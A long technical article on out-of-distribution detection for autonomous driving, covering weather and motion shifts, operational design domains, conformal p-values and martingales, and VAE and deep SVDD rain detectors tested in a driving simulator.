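# Out-of-distribution detection for autonomous driving: unfamiliar weather, lighting and motion in video and time-series data

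## What counts as out of distribution in a driving stream?

Out-of-distribution detection in machine learning identifies inputs that differ from the data a model was trained on. In autonomous driving, the detector is usually a separate program that runs alongside the driving software. It scores how unusual the incoming sensor data are and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers have tested such detectors on rain, fog, snow and darkness, on skidding cars and stuck cameras, and on road users who move in ways that do not appear in the training recordings.

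Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous vehicle's operation into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that builds a 3D picture of the surroundings) supply the raw data. Cars from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, carry all three, according to The Colorado Sun. Perception software turns the data into objects with positions and links those positions over time into tracks, such as that of a cyclist eleven metres ahead who is drifting left. A planner predicts where everything will go and picks a path. Low-level controllers then work the steering and brakes.

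The two middle steps rely heavily on machine learning. A learned component is a function whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the right answers on recorded driving. Training does not constrain the outputs for inputs unlike those recordings. Developers often rely on what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that data on the road will come from the same distribution as the training set. When this assumption fails, the component still returns an answer, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that neural networks often assign too much confidence to their wrong answers.

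In a small experiment, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*) increased the brightness of test pictures given to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the pictures at brightness factor 1, 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4, although the objects in them had not changed. These are thumbnails and not road scenes, and a driving network trained under many kinds of light would presumably do better, but low sun on a wet road poses the same kind of problem.

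An input is *in-distribution* when it resembles the driving model's training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down the distribution of "driving in California"; researchers only have a finite set of recordings. By convention, they count test recordings from the same collection as in-distribution and choose another collection to serve as OOD. Guérin and colleagues are sceptical of how much this relies on choice. Their classifier still got four in five of the factor 2 pictures right, which makes it unclear whether those pictures should count as OOD. They also cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images are almost never geometric blends of training images. Taken strictly, that would leave the training data as the only inputs that are indisputably in-distribution. Guérin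 and colleagues consider calling a *set* of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, but it depends on the particular model and cannot settle whether a single frame is OOD.

### Appearance and motion

In a driving stream, a detector can judge several consecutive frames or sensor readings together. This group is called a *window*, and its length is fixed. A window of length w that starts at time t holds the readings from t to t+w−1. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for abnormal windows in time-series data and mostly uses windows of 16 video frames, which cover 1.6 seconds at ten frames a second. The window slides along the stream, adding each new frame and dropping the oldest.

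Rain, fog, snow, glare and night change how the scene looks, which statisticians call a covariate shift. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same, so the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian" in fog. Hodge and colleagues also list causes other than weather, such as a camera that produces blurred images, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates more than it used to, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

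A shift in motion is harder to identify because each frame may look ordinary. Examples include a skidding car, a camera frozen on one image, and a vehicle ahead that weaves and brakes for no visible reason. Every position on that vehicle's track is a normal place for a car to be, but the track as a whole is not a normal way to drive. Kaur and colleagues call such windows of frames *temporal OODs*. These windows come from outside the training distribution but would pass for in-distribution if the time-dependency between their frames were removed, for example by shuffling them.

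The test needs a careful reading, since shuffled footage of ordinary driving is a jumble too. What matters is whether the frames, as an unordered pile, could have come from normal driving. Imagine 16 frames of a car that starts to slide on a slippery bend. In the first frame the car points along its lane. By the eighth its nose has swung ten degrees inward, and by the sixteenth twenty-five, while the car itself keeps travelling towards the outside of the bend. Shuffle the frames and each one shows a car on a road at some angle to the camera. Recordings of normal driving are full of cars at such angles, in turns and lane changes, so nothing in the pile proves a skid. Put the frames back in order and the mismatch appears: the car points one way and moves another, and a direction of movement exists only across frames. The window is a temporal OOD. (A car that has already come to rest broadside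 across a motorway is a different matter, because one frame of that is enough.)

For a driving model trained only on clear weather, a window of 16 frames showing a street in fog is OOD but not a temporal OOD, because the frames are unfamiliar in any order. After shuffling, every frame is still pale and flat, with the far end of the street missing. A detector that examines one frame at a time therefore has enough information to detect the fog, but very little to detect the skid.

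A frozen camera fits Kaur and colleagues' definition of temporal OOD less neatly than they acknowledge. They count it as temporal because the repeated image is itself normal. But shuffling sixteen copies of one image leaves the clip unchanged and just as suspicious, so the case fits their definition only if the frames are judged one by one. Even then, normal driving can produce a similar clip, because a car waiting at a red light in still traffic records sixteen nearly identical frames.

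The two kinds of shift can occur together. Hodge and colleagues, discussing agents that learn by trial and error, distinguish shifts that change only what the agent observes, such as a switch from day to night, from shifts that change how the world responds, such as a new coefficient of friction at the tyres. Snow causes both, because it whitens the image and lengthens the braking distance. A detector that reacts to the whiteness has not detected the change in grip.

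Both kinds differ from an unknown object on the road, such as a sofa in the fast lane or a type of traffic sign missing from the training images. An unknown object changes the set of right answers, which is called a semantic shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes detecting semantic shift as the mainstream of the field and says only some works address covariate shift. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" is shown a frog, so it cannot be right. A pedestrian detector in fog can still be right, and often will be. Hodge and colleagues add that a vehicle may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a type of sign it has no data on. Good results on unfamiliar objects are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will handle fog, and even weaker evidence of how well it will handle skids.

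### Familiar to one fleet, strange to another

Whether weather is OOD depends on the data used to train and calibrate the detector. Kaur and colleagues trained and calibrated theirs on 33 drives they recorded in clear daytime weather in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so rain, fog, snow and night were all OOD. An ordinary January morning in Minneapolis would be far out of distribution for a fleet with data only from Phoenix and Los Angeles, but routine for one with data from several northern winters.

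Waymo has been moving from the first position towards the second. *Creating an All-Weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) describes winter driving in Detroit, Denver and Washington, loss of traction on ice at closed test courses, and simulation of events too rare to wait for, such as the snow that fell on New Orleans. The company told Denver7 that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet. What counts as out of distribution therefore depends on the training set that the cars share, and a car that has never left Florida can run a model trained on plenty of snow.

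A change of location alters more than the weather. Hodge and colleagues mention a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, climate and road layouts all differ from what its designers expected. What counts as out of distribution also changes each time engineers retrain the driving model on new recordings. A detector fitted to last year's data will keep raising alarms about conditions that this year's model handles well, so engineers have to update the two together.

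### Out of distribution, out of bounds, dangerous

A manufacturer also sets a boundary, the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. In examples from Standardland's *ODD*, one vehicle operates only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and another system works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. A draft UN technical regulation, summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

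The ODD is set by people and can differ from the training distribution, as Waymo's did in 2025. The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that the company had been teaching its software to detect snow and freezing conditions but had not yet validated its cars for driverless operation in snow. A snowy street may therefore be fairly well represented in such a model's training data and still lie outside the ODD. An OOD detector fitted to that data could correctly raise no alarm in a snowstorm, so a separate check has to keep the car from driving. Waymo has since opened driverless rides in Denver, which according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the company's coldest city. Even so, a service in a snowy city need not run during a storm.

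A detector can also be unprepared for inputs inside its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it but appears in only a handful of training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that has enough training images, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, and comparing inputs with the training data will not reveal this failure.

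Whether an input is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is in-distribution or inside the ODD. Light snow in Denver in 2025 could have been in-distribution, outside the ODD and harmless at the same time. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and they argue that a monitor should look for inputs outside that scope, whether or not they resemble the training data. Some OOD inputs are within scope, such as the many brightened pictures that their classifier still got right, and raising an alarm on them reduces availability without improving safety. The model can also be wrong on in-distribution inputs, and an OOD monitor misses those errors. Some errors are harmless, since misreading a sign on an empty road may not change what the car does next.

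Papers use the term OOD differently. Hodge and colleagues apply it both to inputs outside the ODD and to inputs inside it that the model covers badly. Dario and colleagues apply it only to the second kind. They draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD, though they grant that in theory the two need not be related. Their own test case, a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, did not fit this nested picture at first. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, satisfied the ODD, and they discarded the rest before training. Waymo's snow does not fit the picture either. For weather on roads, it is simpler and less confusing to define OOD relative to the training data alone and treat the ODD as a separate question.

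### The monitor beside the driving system

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a system while it operates. An OOD monitor takes a frame or window of the driving model's input data and scores it with a function fitted to the training data. If the score passes a threshold, which engineers usually set beforehand from in-distribution data, the monitor raises an alarm that requires a response.

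Dario and colleagues built a very simple monitor for their runway images. It computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the image if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training images, for instance in the outermost 1%. Fog washes out colours and erases edges, so the monitor has a fair chance of catching it, but a skid would barely change any of the four values. If each check flags 1% of ordinary images, the four together can flag up to 4%. At ten frames a second, a 4% rate means a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average.

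They place the OOD monitor second of three. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the written limits of the ODD. The OOD monitor then examines the image before the network runs, and the third inspects the network's internal activity afterwards for signs that the network has gone wrong. Other designs merge these roles. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors that form part of the driving model, which need little compute but fail when it does, from separate detectors wrapped around it.

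Hodge and colleagues mention responding with a call to a human operator, a fallback mode with reduced performance and, on a longer timescale, retraining. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle that detects the end of its defined conditions should either hand control to a human driver or reach a minimum risk condition, which in practice often means a controlled stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on automated valet parking, lets a vehicle that only appeared to leave its ODD carry on once it has confirmed that it is still inside, for example after a brief error in its location. This suits a car park, where the regulation caps the speed at 30 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 13 metres in the time a 16-frame window takes to fill at ten frames a second, compared with 48 metres at 108 km/h on a motorway.

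## What is a non-conformity measure, and what does it guarantee?

A *non-conformity measure* is a function that scores how strange an input is relative to the training data. The result is called a non-conformity score. Almost any function will do. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention the average distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training set. For camera images, they use the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a frame to a few hidden variables and rebuilds it. An engineer can't decide when to raise an alarm from the score alone, because an error of 40 may be routine for one camera and extreme for another. Inductive conformal anomaly detection solves this by ranking each new score among the scores of ordinary driving.

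Engineers first split their in-distribution recordings into a proper training set and a *calibration set*. They fit the measure to the proper training set only, run it on every item in the calibration set and store those scores. The split matters because a network usually rebuilds the frames it trained on better than new ones, so ordinary driving would look strange beside them. On the road, the detector scores the new window, counts the calibration scores that are at least as high, and computes the *conformal p-value*:

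p = (calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (all calibration scores + 1)

A low value of p means that the window is unusual. The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below a threshold ε, such as 0.05, that the engineers chose beforehand.

Kaur and colleagues held back 13 of their 33 clear-weather drives for calibration and took one window from each at a time. Suppose those 13 windows score between 0.2 and 1.9. If a new window scores 1.5 and two calibration windows score higher, its p-value is 3/14, or about 0.21, which is unremarkable. Any score above 1.9, whether 2.5 or 250, gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/14, or about 0.07. A single test at a threshold of 0.05 can therefore never flag a window with only 13 calibration windows. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of calibration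 scores for a threshold ε as (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01.

### Why the bound holds for any measure

If a new window is drawn from the same distribution as the calibration windows, and independently of them, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 14 scores. It has a 1 in 14 chance of ranking first and a 2 in 14 chance of ranking in the top two. With n calibration scores, the chance that p is at most ε is (n + 1)ε, rounded down to a whole number and divided by n + 1. This never exceeds ε, and ties between scores can only lower it. The probability of a false alarm on an ordinary window is therefore at most the threshold ε.

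The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new window itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out and divide the count by the number of calibration scores. With only 13 calibration windows, p would then be zero for one ordinary window in 14, so even a test at 0.01 would have a 7% false-alarm rate. They had 2,040 calibration images, so the omission raises the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which is slightly weaker than independence. Exchangeability means that when the new score is pooled with the others, every ordering of the scores is equally probable.

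The bound on false alarms holds for any non-conformity measure, so it doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch unfamiliar conditions. A detector that gave each window a random score would raise false alarms on at most 5% of clear-weather windows, but it would also flag only about 5% of windows in thick fog. A measure that scored fog as less strange than clear weather would flag even fewer foggy windows. Kaur and colleagues used simulated fog to compare three detectors that all carry the conformal bound. With thresholds that let 90% of clear-weather windows pass, two detectors caught under 3% of the foggy windows and the third caught 98%.

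### Combining several p-values

Detectors often combine several p-values, partly to get below the floor that the calibration set imposes and partly because one odd frame is a poor reason to stop a car. *Fisher's method* multiplies n p-values into a product t and converts it back into a single p-value:

combined p = t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!]

For three p-values of 0.1, t is 0.001 and −ln t is about 6.91. The bracket is 1 + 6.91 + 23.86 = 31.77, so the combined value is about 0.032, which makes the three results more unusual together than any one of them alone. Three p-values of 1/14 combine to about 0.015, so a detector with 13 calibration windows can fire after all. Kaur and colleagues' CODiT combines twenty p-values for each window in this way.

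The formula is correct only if the p-values are independent. If the three values of 0.1 are copies of one another, the extra two add no evidence and the right answer is still 0.1, but the formula returns 0.032. A test at 0.05 on three copies raises an alarm whenever the underlying p-value is below about 0.12, so its real false-alarm rate is about 12%. With twenty copies the rate is 25%. Most sets of p-values are partly dependent. Kaur and colleagues treat CODiT's twenty values as independent because the detector makes fresh random choices for each, but all twenty are computed from the same 16 frames, and an ordinary window that happens to be difficult will probably score high repeatedly.

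A second source of dependence, the shared calibration set, affects even windows from unrelated drives. If the calibration windows happen to have low scores, every new window looks stranger than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that p-values sharing a calibration set of n scores have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). This correlation is small, but its effect grows as tests accumulate. With a large calibration set and three test inputs for each calibration input, a Fisher test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. The rate approaches 50% as the ratio of test inputs to calibration inputs grows.

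Bates and colleagues also developed a correction to Fisher's test, described in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023). Fisher's test sums −2 ln p over the p-values and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its expected value by some margin. The correction multiplies that margin by √(1 + m/n) for m test inputs and n calibration inputs, so the margin doubles when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs. For large samples, this accounts for the shared calibration set, but the test inputs must still be independent of one another.

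### Betting against ordinary driving

A *conformal martingale* combines p-values one at a time as they arrive, which suits a video stream better. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes it as a game in which a player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on a sequence of events without ever risking bankruptcy. Here the player bets that the next p-value will be low. The *power martingale* multiplies the capital by a × p^(a−1) after each p-value p, where a is between 0 and 1.

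With a = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1. The bet is then fair, so a large capital is evidence that something has changed. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches a level C when nothing has changed is at most 1/C. If the first two p-values are both 0.01, the capital rises from 1 to 25, a level that at most 4% of unchanged streams would ever reach.

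This bound is attractive for driving because it covers the whole stream, not just one window. It is also fairly tight. For a 5% false-alarm probability, Ville's inequality sets the alarm level at 20, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) estimates by simulation that 18.7 would have been enough in one conformal test.

However, the player typically loses money during ordinary driving, because an average multiplier of 1 comes from many small losses and a few large gains. With a = 0.5, the typical multiplier is about 0.82. After 100 ordinary p-values, or ten seconds at ten a second, the capital has typically fallen to about four billionths of its starting value. If fog then produces a run of p-values of 0.01, it takes 14 of them to raise the capital above 20, whereas a new game would take two. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that its martingales always lose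 capital when the data are exchangeable. Practical detectors therefore restart the game or feed the results into CUSUM, a running sum that resets at zero. Ville's inequality then applies to each game separately, but no longer to the whole drive.

### Frames in a stream are not exchangeable

The frames of a driving video are not exchangeable, because shuffling them visibly changes the video. This affects the detector because the frames' non-conformity scores are not exchangeable either. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, with nothing out of distribution, the VAE could not accurately reconstruct a speed-limit sign. The p-values fell as the car approached the sign and recovered after the car had passed it. The detector counted each of those frames as new evidence, although they all showed the same sign.

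Cai and Koutsoukos concede that camera frames are correlated in time, so a martingale running over them would keep growing even on in-distribution data. Their second detector therefore uses only the last 5 to 20 frames. They argue that if frames arrive much faster than the scene changes, these frames differ mainly by random noise and are close to exchangeable. The bound still fails, because ten nearly identical frames may be exchangeable with one another but are not exchangeable with calibration images from other moments. Their p-values will be nearly equal, and about one ordinary scene in twenty has a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ten p-values of 0.05 multiply the capital by 3,125. Under Ville's inequality, at most one stream in 3,125 should reach that level, but about one scene in twenty does.

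Their results on a simulated emergency-braking system show the gap. The detector uses deep SVDD, which scores a frame by the distance between a network's output for it and a centre learned from ordinary images. In one setting, it raised an alarm when the natural logarithm of the martingale over 20 frames passed 16, which corresponds to a martingale value of nearly nine million. If the p-values had been independent, at most about one ordinary episode in 60,000 would have triggered an alarm, counting 140 frames to an episode, but one in 108 did. That is still a low false-alarm rate, and other settings had no false alarms, but these results come from a search for thresholds that worked well in the simulator, not from the conformal bound.

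Part of the guarantee still holds when windows are correlated. If each window, taken by itself, comes from the same distribution as the calibration windows, its false-alarm probability is at most ε. Correlation then makes false alarms cluster but doesn't change their expected number on a drive. At ten windows a second and a threshold of 0.05, that number can be as high as 1,800 an hour. To reduce it to one an hour with single-window tests, engineers would need a threshold of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 calibration windows.

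### An average over calibration sets and over conditions

The probability in the guarantee also accounts for the random choice of calibration data. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence of inputs would need an independent calibration set for every input. At ten windows a second, that would use up 130 recorded drives each second, so their detector uses the same sets throughout, as other detectors do. A manufacturer has one calibration set, and if that set is unrepresentative by chance, it affects the detector for every mile that the fleet drives.

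Luck matters less when the calibration set is larger. Suppose a team has 19 independent calibration windows and its detector fires whenever a new score exceeds all of their scores. Averaged over many such teams, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but any given team has a 0.9¹⁹ (about 13.5%) chance of a true rate above 10%. With 999 windows and the same 5% target, nearly every team would have a true rate between 3.6% and 6.4%.

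A team can also get a stronger guarantee. If it collects 45 independent windows and again raises an alarm only above the highest score, it can be 90% confident that the detector's true false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. This detector is stricter, with an average false-alarm rate of 2.2%, so it will miss some milder shifts. Bates and colleagues developed p-values that give this kind of guarantee at every threshold simultaneously, and they also found that the stronger guarantee sometimes leads to fewer detections.

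Even with a perfect calibration set, the bound on the false alarm rate holds only on average over driving conditions. If tunnels make up 2% of ordinary driving, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 may raise a false alarm on every window inside a tunnel and on about 3% of all other windows, and still stay within the overall bound of 5%.

Lindemann and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a rate for every individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite list of possible inputs. Engineers can partly address this by listing conditions in advance (tunnels, bridges, multi-storey car parks) and calibrating each one separately. Each condition then needs its own 19 windows at a threshold of 0.05, and unlisted conditions get no protection. Rare conditions could require a lot of recording, but the effort seems worthwhile where false alarms would otherwise be concentrated in one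 predictable place.

### One window per drive

To deal with correlation, Kaur and colleagues take exactly one randomly chosen window from each calibration drive. This makes the calibration windows independent of one another, provided the drives are. But it reduces each recording to a single number, which is why they had 13 calibration windows instead of thousands. It also gives a two-minute drive the same weight as an hour-long one, although a car spends far more of its time on long drives. The windows the car processes on the road remain as correlated as before.

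Their own check of the false-alarm rate did not follow the rule. They used about 862 overlapping windows from 34 calibration drives of cars going straight, and tested on the remaining 14 drives. They repeated this with five random splits and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5, and the average false-alarm rate matched the threshold each time. This is reassuring about the average, and it suggests that overlapping windows harm calibration less than one might fear from the theory. It provides no evidence about thresholds of one in a thousand or lower, which a car would need.

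### Weighting the calibration scores

Calibration data can also go out of date as seasons change and cameras age. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, deal with such drift by giving each calibration score a weight between 0 and 1. They work on prediction intervals, which rest on the same ranking of scores, and their result carries over directly to alarms. The weighted p-value is 1 plus the weights of all calibration scores at least as high as the new one, divided by 1 plus the total weight. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

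ε + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration score i, and dᵢ measures how noticeable it would be if that score and the new one swapped places. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the swap is always obvious. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is 0, so weighting does not weaken the original guarantee.

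Suppose a car is driving in winter with 50 calibration scores from summer and 50 from winter. Let d be 0.4 for the summer scores and 0.02 for the winter ones. With equal weights, the extra term is 21/101, so a nominal 5% false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. If the engineers cut the summer weights from 1 to 0.1, the extra term drops to 3/56 and the highest possible false-alarm rate falls to about 10%. But the lowest possible p-value rises from 1/101 to 1/56, because the summer scores now count for little.

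Barber and colleagues found that, on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a long stretch, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it. But engineers can't measure the distances dᵢ from a real data stream, so they can use the formula to understand what good weights would achieve, but not to verify that a particular set of weights is good. They also have to fix the weights without looking at the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests higher weights for more recent data, which is sensible when the distribution drifts slowly.

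*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the weights automatically. Its scores are the errors of a time-series foundation model, a forecasting network already trained on a large and varied collection of signals, so users don't have to train their own. After every ten readings, the method adjusts the weights so that recent p-values spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they should when there are no anomalies. It keeps the total weight above 99, which allows p-values down to about 0.01.

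They tested the method on seven collections of single-signal data, none from a car's sensors. With the forecasting model Chronos, it had a false-positive rate of 7.7%, against 11.1% for unweighted conformal p-values, and it also detected anomalies somewhat better. Two other forecasting models gave similar improvements. This evidence is limited because the results varied more between collections than between methods, and because they chose each method's best threshold using the correct labels. Barber and colleagues also proved their bound for weights fixed in advance, whereas this method learns its weights from the same scores it tests, so the bound does not directly apply.

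For driving, the more serious problem is that the method detects the change at the edge of an anomalous stretch but then quickly adapts to the anomalous data. Martinez Gil and colleagues report this behavior and count it as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. Fewer alarms are reasonable when an operator has seen the first one and is already investigating.

Adaptive conformal prediction, a related technique that Lindemann and colleagues describe, behaves the same way. It lowers the threshold after each alarm and raises it slightly after each quiet reading, so that the long-run alarm rate settles at the target regardless of the data. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, eleven alarms in a row push the threshold below zero, and no window can trigger another alarm until it recovers. At ten windows a second, the detector in a car entering a fog bank would stop raising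 alarms after about a second, even though the driving model handles fog no better than before. Engineers can prevent this by comparing the stream only with scores recorded before the drive, but the detector will then also raise alarms about every harmless change since those recordings.

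## How do detectors recognise unfamiliar weather and lighting?

A detector has to turn the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour camera frame into a single non-conformity score that rises in unfamiliar rain, fog or darkness but stays low when an ordinary lorry drives past. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) sorts OOD detectors into four families. Reconstruction-based detectors measure how badly a network rebuilds the input. Distance-based detectors measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Density-based detectors fit a probability model to the training data and flag inputs in its low-density regions. Classification-based detectors rely on a classifier's predictions, so they are poorly suited to driving networks that output a distance or a steering angle.

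### Rebuilding the frame, or mapping it to a point

A variational autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a frame into a mean and a standard deviation for each of its hidden variables, which researchers call latent variables. The decoder takes a random draw from those distributions and produces a new frame from it. Training pushes the new frame towards the original and keeps the latent distributions close to a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The non-conformity score is the squared difference between the original frame x and the rebuilt frame x̂, added up over all pixels:

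score = ‖x − x̂‖²

The score rises when the decoder can't reproduce part of a frame. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, show frames rebuilt by a VAE trained on little or no rain. In heavy rain, the VAE fails to reproduce details such as the water on the ground, and the score rises. The score also rose at the speed-limit sign described earlier, so a high value doesn't always mean the weather has changed.

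Deep SVDD doesn't rebuild anything. It trains a network φ to send every ordinary frame to nearly the same point c, and the score is the squared distance from that point:

score = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network could achieve this perfectly by returning c for every image, which would make it useless as a detector. To prevent that, engineers choose c before training, as the average of the untuned network's outputs, and leave out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input. Even then, training suppresses differences between ordinary frames. If heavy rain changes a frame in much the same way as light rain, only more strongly, the network may suppress part of that change too.

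### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both measures in 2020 on an emergency-braking system in the CARLA simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a controller trained by trial and error uses that estimate to brake. The goal is to stop one to three metres short of the other car. In testing, the network's estimates were off by 0.56 metres on average.

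CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100. The training images covered settings from 0 to 20, and anything higher counted as OOD. The same 8,160 images trained the distance network, the VAE and the SVDD network, and another 2,040 images formed the calibration set. The rain changed the images but did not affect the car's grip, so any failure to stop came from misreading the image.

In 200 episodes, the setting started between 0 and 10 and rose gradually. It stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and exceeded 20 in the other 92. In one dry episode, the car stopped 1.98 metres from the obstacle. In a rainy episode, the setting passed 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the obstacle.

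The detectors caught the rain in all 92 OOD episodes. The table gives ranges over two or more alarm settings for each detector. N is the number of reconstructions per frame for the VAE, and the number of consecutive frames judged together for deep SVDD.

| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay (frames) | Median time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 to 2 | 17.9 to 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
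| VAE | 10 | 0 | 18.7 to 19.3 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 to 2 | 17.6 to 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 to 2 | 15.1 to 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 to 1 | 14.4 to 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 to 1 | 12.0 to 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

At 20 frames a second, these delays run from 0.6 seconds to just over one second. They depend on how quickly the rain intensified as well as on the detector. The rain setting rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so 18 frames after passing 20 it had reached 29 at most. A frame at setting 21 looks almost the same as one at 19, and no detector could reasonably tell them apart. A sudden cloudburst would probably trigger the alarm sooner, and a slower build-up would trigger it later.

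Deep SVDD ran faster and, with a window of 20 frames, raised the alarm sooner. It could do so despite the long window because the alarm can fire before rainy frames fill the window. Its running time doesn't depend on N because each new frame needs only one pass through the network.

The VAE's running time grows in proportion to the number of reconstructions. Twenty reconstructions take 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, although Cai and Koutsoukos write that all the detection times are much smaller than that interval. When they repeated the measurement for the 2022 paper, it was still about 65 milliseconds. The distance network needs about 4 milliseconds, so even the fastest VAE setting takes nearly five times as long as the network it monitors.

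The 2020 paper also tested an attack in which black lines painted on the road steer a self-driving network off course. The detectors, trained on 506 images without such lines, flagged all 105 attacked episodes. Painted lines are a sharp, local change, though, so this result is weak evidence of how either measure would respond to a gradual change in light.

### What a searched threshold leaves of the guarantee

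The VAE detector turns each reconstruction error into a conformal p-value, combines the p-values for a frame in a martingale (the betting score from the previous section), and feeds the logarithm of the martingale into CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one setting, δ was 6 and τ was 156. Each frame with a log martingale of 20 then adds 20 − 6 = 14 to S, so a run of such frames triggers the alarm at the twelfth frame.

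The values of δ and τ came from a search, as did the SVDD thresholds in the previous section. This search was for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames. The conformal step still puts VAE and SVDD scores on a common scale, but the conformal bound gives no false-alarm rate for a sum that passes 156, so that rate has to be measured in test drives, as with any other detector.

The experiment is too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 2.7% per episode, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 108 episodes. An episode lasts about seven seconds, so a detector with no false alarms in this experiment could still produce around 14 an hour in continuous use. The threshold search makes the result less reliable, because Cai and Koutsoukos describe no separate set of episodes for it, and thresholds chosen on the test episodes will look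 better there than on new ones.

### Ten reconstructions of one frame

Each draw from the VAE's latent distributions gives a slightly different rebuilt frame, so ten draws give ten errors and ten p-values. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos argued that these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the frame is ordinary. In 2022, they wrote instead that the p-values are neither independent nor uniform, because the draws all depend on the same input.

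The later version is right because the decoder reconstructs the speed-limit sign badly every time, so the ten p-values are nearly identical. Extra samples average out the sampling randomness, but they add no information about whether the frame is unusual for the road.

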